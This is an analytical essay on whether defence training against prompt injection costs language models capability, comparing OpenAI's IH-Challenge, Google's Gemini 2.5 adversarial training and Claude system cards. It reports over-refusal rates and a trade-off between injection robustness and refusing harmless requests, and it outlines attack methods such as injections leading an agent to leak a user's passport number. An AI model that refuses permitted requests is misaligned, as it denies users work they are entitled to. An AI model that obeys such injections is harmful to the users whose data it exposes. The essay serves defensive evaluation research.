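Guo and colleagues followed three rules when they built the training tasks. The first was to use easy underlying tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" or writing valid JSON, a strict data format. With harder tasks, the attacker could win just by raising the difficulty, for example by turning a short count into a count of thousands of words. The defender would then fail for reasons unrelated to whose instructions it should follow.

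The second rule was that a short program must be able to grade every response. This excluded ordinary jailbreaks, because deciding whether an answer is harmful usually requires another language model, which the defender could learn to fool. The attacker writes only the lower-ranked message, so the program's test stays valid whatever the attack contains.

The third rule was to vary the tasks so that no shortcut works on all of them. Some tasks have one rule, and others combine two to six. A third group asks the model to find something in a message, such as the last city mentioned, and report it in an exact format. The training loop also includes anti-refusal tasks, which are harmless requests that look like ones the model should refuse. In one, the trusted message gives a password and states that it is not confidential, so the model should reveal it when asked.

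Guo and colleagues also trained versions without some of these groups:

| Training tasks | Robustness | Score on harmless requests | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four groups | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| no anti-refusal tasks | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| only combined rules and exact formats | 92.4% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 75.1% |

The last two columns come from conversations on sensitive subjects. Leaving out the anti-refusal tasks made the model slightly more robust but lowered its helpfulness by 16 points. On harmless requests, the original GPT-5-Mini averaged 85% on the same two tests, so training without these tasks would have left that average about the same.

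Also dropping the single-rule tasks recovered most of the lost helpfulness, probably because a model can satisfy a single rule such as "never reveal the PIN" by refusing, but not if its response must also be valid JSON. Combining rules therefore discourages refusal even when no task targets it directly.

### What "minimal capability regression" covers

The abstract of the IH-Challenge paper reports a large gain in robustness "with minimal capability regression". The main results are:

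| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| success rate of human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 83% | 83% |
| AIME 2024 | 93% | 94% |
| chat win rate against o1 | 71% | 66% |
| user preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The human attackers could revise their attempts after seeing the model's responses, and OpenAI paid them extra for successes, which made the test harder than a fixed set of prompts. The trained model also became safer on sensitive requests. With a written safety policy in its prompt, it behaved unsafely 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5-Mini.

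The phrase "minimal capability regression" fits the science and mathematics scores, although both tests are too small to rule out a loss of several points. It is less accurate for the two measures of ordinary conversation, which both fell. The body of the paper describes these drops as "slight regressions", but OpenAI's web post lists the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions".

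The win rate comes from a private set of questions, and the paper does not give the set's size. If the two models' results are independent, a drop from 71% to 66% would exceed the usual noise only if the set had more than about 660 questions. A drop is still plausible because Self-RedTeam also lowered the quality of open-ended answers while leaving knowledge scores almost unchanged. The grading programs in IH-Challenge check only whether a response follows the trusted rule, so a clumsy response can earn the same reward as a well-written one.

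Guo and colleagues did not report a run without the writing and tool-use tasks they mixed in, so their results don't show how much those tasks protected general ability. A run on those tasks alone would show whether chat quality fell because of the adversarial training or because of further reinforcement learning of any kind.

None of the four capability measures tests coding or multi-step work with tools. The trained model's score on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test rose from 44% to 100%, but that shows only that it resisted the attacks. The first SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B collapsed on agent tasks, so a good GPQA score is weak evidence that an agent still works.

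The same paper gives some evidence on combining defence training with safeguards outside the model, such as repeating the trusted instruction after the untrusted text. On the original GPT-5-Mini, some of these safeguards raised robustness but slightly reduced capability. On the trained model, small gains in robustness came with larger capability losses, and some safeguards made both worse. However, an output monitor, which uses a second copy of the model to check each response, reduced the success rate of people who adapted their attacks, from 11.7% to 7.1%.

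### Google's adversarial training of Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind makes a stronger claim about capability with less evidence. In Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the company's researchers describe how they prepared Gemini 2.5 for work with email, calendars and other tools:

1. They generated varied conversations in which an agent uses tools and has access to private information, such as a passport number.
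2. Automated attackers wrote many thousands of injections that made the model send this information to an outsider.
3. The researchers collected better responses to the same injections by adding a warning to the model's prompt. A classifier kept only responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's.
4. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give these responses, and further adversarial training used reinforcement learning.

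The team generated the target responses with a Gemini model to keep them close to its normal output and limit any loss of quality. Meta SecAlign uses self-generated labels for much the same reason.

The table shows how often three automated attack methods succeeded. The attackers optimised their injections against each model separately. The fine-tuning data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

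| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe the average reduction as about 47%, meaning percentage points. The average of the six attack success rates fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, so the later model stopped roughly half of the attacks that would have worked on the earlier one. The most effective method still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar tool.

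On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers say that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested only these older attacks. Some of the drop might have occurred without any defence training, since attacks tuned to one model often work less well on another.

Google writes that the notion that adversarial training always makes models less capable "does not hold in practice" if developers make a concerted effort. It supports this with one number, a score of 1392 for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The score matched those of other leading models at the time.

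That score shows that an adversarially trained model can be very good at conversation. It doesn't show what the training cost, because there is no score for the same model without it. On the usual rating scale, a model that wins a share $w$ of its comparisons with another is ahead by

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$$

points. GPT-5-Mini's fall from 71% to 66% against o1 corresponds to about 40 points. If adversarial training had cost Gemini as much, it would have scored about 1432 without the training, and nothing in the published score of 1392 would reveal the loss. LMArena also says little about whether an agent completes its tasks.

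### Robustness and refusals in Claude's system cards

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card, a long document of safety and capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers prompt injection, over-refusal and ordinary capabilities. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable is the general release.

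On a benchmark of injections from public attack competitions, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5. The new model refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's main test when it had no system prompt, and it beat its predecessor on most capability tests. The pattern is less tidy when the comparison includes more models and other injection tests:

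| Model | Browser injections that succeed | Coding injections that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Permitted security requests helped with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 19.47% | 0.59% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 90.93% | 0.09% | 99.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 86.87% | 0.01% | 99.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 56.87% | 0% | 98.4% |

The injection figures are for models that reason before answering and run without Anthropic's additional protections against injection. The coding attacker was unusually strong because Gray Swan, the security company that built it, had trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The last column uses the Mythos versions of the two Fable models.

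Sonnet 5 was the hardest to attack and refused the most harmless requests, which may reflect a trade-off, but four models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish a trend. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic likewise reported that the model resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused security-related coding requests more often. Sonnet 5's refusal rate on ordinary sensitive questions was still below 1%. The last column is even less informative because it is based on 61 prompts, and the highest and lowest results differ by the equivalent of fewer than two prompts.

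A larger problem is that the injection and refusal figures for Fable 5.1 come from different systems. In the injection tests, a classifier could divert a request that seemed to involve hacking or biology to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in the strong coding test went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the requests the classifier let through may have contained weaker attacks.

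Anthropic did not use the production safeguards in the tests of harmless requests and permitted security work. The 0% refusal rate therefore doesn't count harmless requests that a classifier would block or divert to the older model, and Anthropic says in the card that the classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses. A user whose request is diverted still gets an answer, so a test of over-refusal might record no loss even if the answer is worse.

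Cards are hard to compare with one another because the benchmarks change. The technology news site The Decoder reported from the July card for Opus 5 that 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The September card gives 4.8% for the same Opus 5, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. On this expanded benchmark, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%, almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's, but comparing it with the July figure would suggest that the rate had only halved.

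Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports large capability gains over Opus 4.8, better resistance to injection, and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent Claude model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. But Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises on refusals and on "caution that builds up", so excessive caution apparently remains a practical concern, whatever its cause.

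### The missing comparison in release reports

A new release usually differs from the last one in its training data, size and methods as well as its defence training. The change in its task score is therefore

$$S_{\text{new}}-S_{\text{old}}=\text{effect of defence training}+\text{effect of everything else}.$$

A table of successive models' scores does not separate the effect of defence training from the effects of other changes. A release that scores 8 points higher on coding could have gained 11 points from better general training and lost 3 to defence training, or gained all 8 from other changes and lost nothing to defence training.

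Comparing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0 may understate how much adversarial training improved safety, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they think Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly explains why some attacks still worked so well.

IH-Challenge avoids most of this uncertainty because it compares GPT-5-Mini with a further-trained version of the same model. Companies rarely publish such a comparison for a main release, although they may already have suitable models. Anthropic, for example, makes "helpful-only" versions of its models with reduced harmlessness training, and used one to test how well Mythos 5.1 could run a deceptive influence campaign. Comparing that version's scores on ordinary coding, science and agent tasks with the released model's would give a much better estimate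 of the safety tax. To isolate the effect of training against prompt injections, Anthropic would also need a version that left out only that training.
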